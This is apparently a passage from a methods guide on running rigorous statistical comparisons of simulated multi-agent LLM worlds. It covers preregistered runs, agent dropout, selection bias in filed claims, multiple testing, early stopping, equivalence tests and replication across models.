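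These rules help only if outsiders can tell which runs are missing. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) describe a system in which researchers sign a list of all planned runs before starting, and every run must produce a signed record. They tested it on 30 simulated hotel transactions. When they withheld one record, the system changed its verdict on completeness from "pass" to "inconclusive" and no longer approved even a description of the results. The record-keeping added about 0.02% to the time the model took.

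The system can't detect runs that never entered it, or a list that was biased from the start. In the test, a single operator also held all the signing keys. But publishing a list of the 16 planned worlds and their seeds in advance would at least stop the sales company from quietly dropping an unwelcome pair.

### Agents that drop out

A world that runs to the end can still lose some of its agents. In Jin and colleagues' three largest worlds, the number of active researchers fell from 5,000 to about 2,530 over ten years. About 41% of the researchers who explored distant topics were still active at the end, compared with about 53% of the others. Such losses can shift a world's average even if no individual agent changes, just as copying the top scorers can.

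Suppose a sales world starts with five agents that re-test 80% of their findings and five that re-test 40%, an average of 60%. If the company switches off three of the careful agents because of their low counts, the average drops to about 51%. To separate this effect from drift, the researcher can save a copy of each agent when it is switched off and keep its last measured behaviour in the average. This shows how much the original agents changed while they were working, but not how they would have changed later.

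### Comparing only the claims that agents submit

The evaluator affects which claims agents file, so comparing only filed claims can be misleading. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in easy claims, of which 90% are true, and 80% confidence in hard claims, of which 50% are true. Its judgment is the same in both worlds. Under the verifying evaluator, it files ten easy claims, and its confidence matches its accuracy. Under the counting evaluator, it files the same ten plus 20 hard ones. Its average confidence is then about 83% and its accuracy about 63%, so it appears to have become overconfident by 20 points.

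The counting agent files weaker claims, and the company should care about that. But the comparison doesn't show that counting impaired the agent's ability to judge evidence. To test that, the researcher needs measurements on the same claims in both worlds, either from neutral probes or from a log of every claim the agents considered.

Science Utopia provides a similar example. Among accepted papers, those furthest from their authors' recent work averaged 1.98 citations within three years, compared with 0.95 for the closest. But only 21.8% of the furthest papers were accepted, compared with 48.0% of the closest. If rejected papers count as uncited, the averages per submitted paper are about 0.43 and 0.46, and the apparent advantage of distant topics disappears.

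The researcher can often avoid the problem by choosing a denominator that the evaluator can't change. If both worlds receive the same 200 questions, the researcher can compare the share of questions that led to a false claim, but not the share of filed claims that are false, because the evaluator affects how many claims are filed and how hard they are.

### Testing many measures

A researcher who tests several measures is more likely to find a difference by chance. With five independent measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 measures it is 64%.

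Reasonable measures can also disagree. In each altered world, Chauhan scored the agent's law on whether it predicted new data and whether it was the right law. With altered air resistance, all five laws predicted well but only one was right. With altered gravity, four of the five were right but only one predicted well. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could call either set a success.

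The researcher should therefore name one main measure before the experiment and treat the rest as supporting evidence. If several measures matter equally, a simple correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by their number. The stricter threshold is hard to meet with few pairs. With five measures it is 0.01, so the p-value of 0.016 in the example would no longer be significant. With six pairs and two measures, no result could reach the threshold of 0.025.

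In a less wasteful method, the researcher flips the signs of all the differences within a pair together and records the largest standardized effect for each combination of flips across pairs. The researcher then compares the largest observed effect with these values. Flipping each pair's differences together accounts for any correlation between the measures.

### Stopping when the result looks good

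If the researcher had checked the eight pairs as they finished, the first three would have shown drifts of −12, −9 and −15 points. An ordinary t-test on these gives a p-value of 0.02. Stopping there would have produced an estimate of −12 points, 50% larger than the final −8.

Repeated checks also raise the rate of false alarms, as they did in Li's experiment with a judge's anchor scores. If a researcher tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. The simplest precaution is to fix the number of pairs in advance. Stopping early because the money has run out is harmless if the results did not affect the decision. A researcher who wants the option to stop early for a clear result can use a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

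### When the interval is wide

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that counting has no effect. Zhu and Chang's system explicitly distinguishes inconclusive results from evidence of no effect. In one set of simulated hotel transactions, the estimated effect of a safeguard was +37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. The data were compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect, and the system labelled the result inconclusive.

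Before claiming that there is practically no drift, the researcher has to decide how much drift would matter. Suppose the company would ignore drift of less than 3 points in either direction. A standard equivalence test then requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −3 and +3. With eight pairs as variable as those in the example, the interval extends 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be inconclusive. If there were really no drift, the researcher would need nearly 30 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

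### What repeated seeds can show

Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the average drift in worlds that the same simulator could generate with the same model, instructions and tools. It doesn't show what another model would do. If all eight pairs start from one saved copy of day 5, the seeds may not cover the simulator's full range, because every result depends on what happened in those first five days. Each pair should start from a separately generated world.

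Zheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with five other models, using three runs per condition in each of two scenarios. The average effect of interaction was positive for all five models, but it varied and was only 0.125 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 0.9 for the main model. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is uncertain because the runs with and without interaction used different model identifiers.

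They report a one-sided p-value of 0.031 for the agreement among the five models. The two-sided value is 0.0625, the lowest that five observations can give, which is also why five pairs of worlds are too few. Four models with eight pairs each would also give 32 pairs, but only four observations for a claim about language models in general. Related models may also share training data and methods, so they may provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

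The sales company needs to know only how the model it deploys will behave. Eight or more pairs with that model are therefore more useful to it than one pair with each of eight models, as long as the simulated records and questions resemble its own. It would need to run new pairs whenever it switched to a new version of the model.
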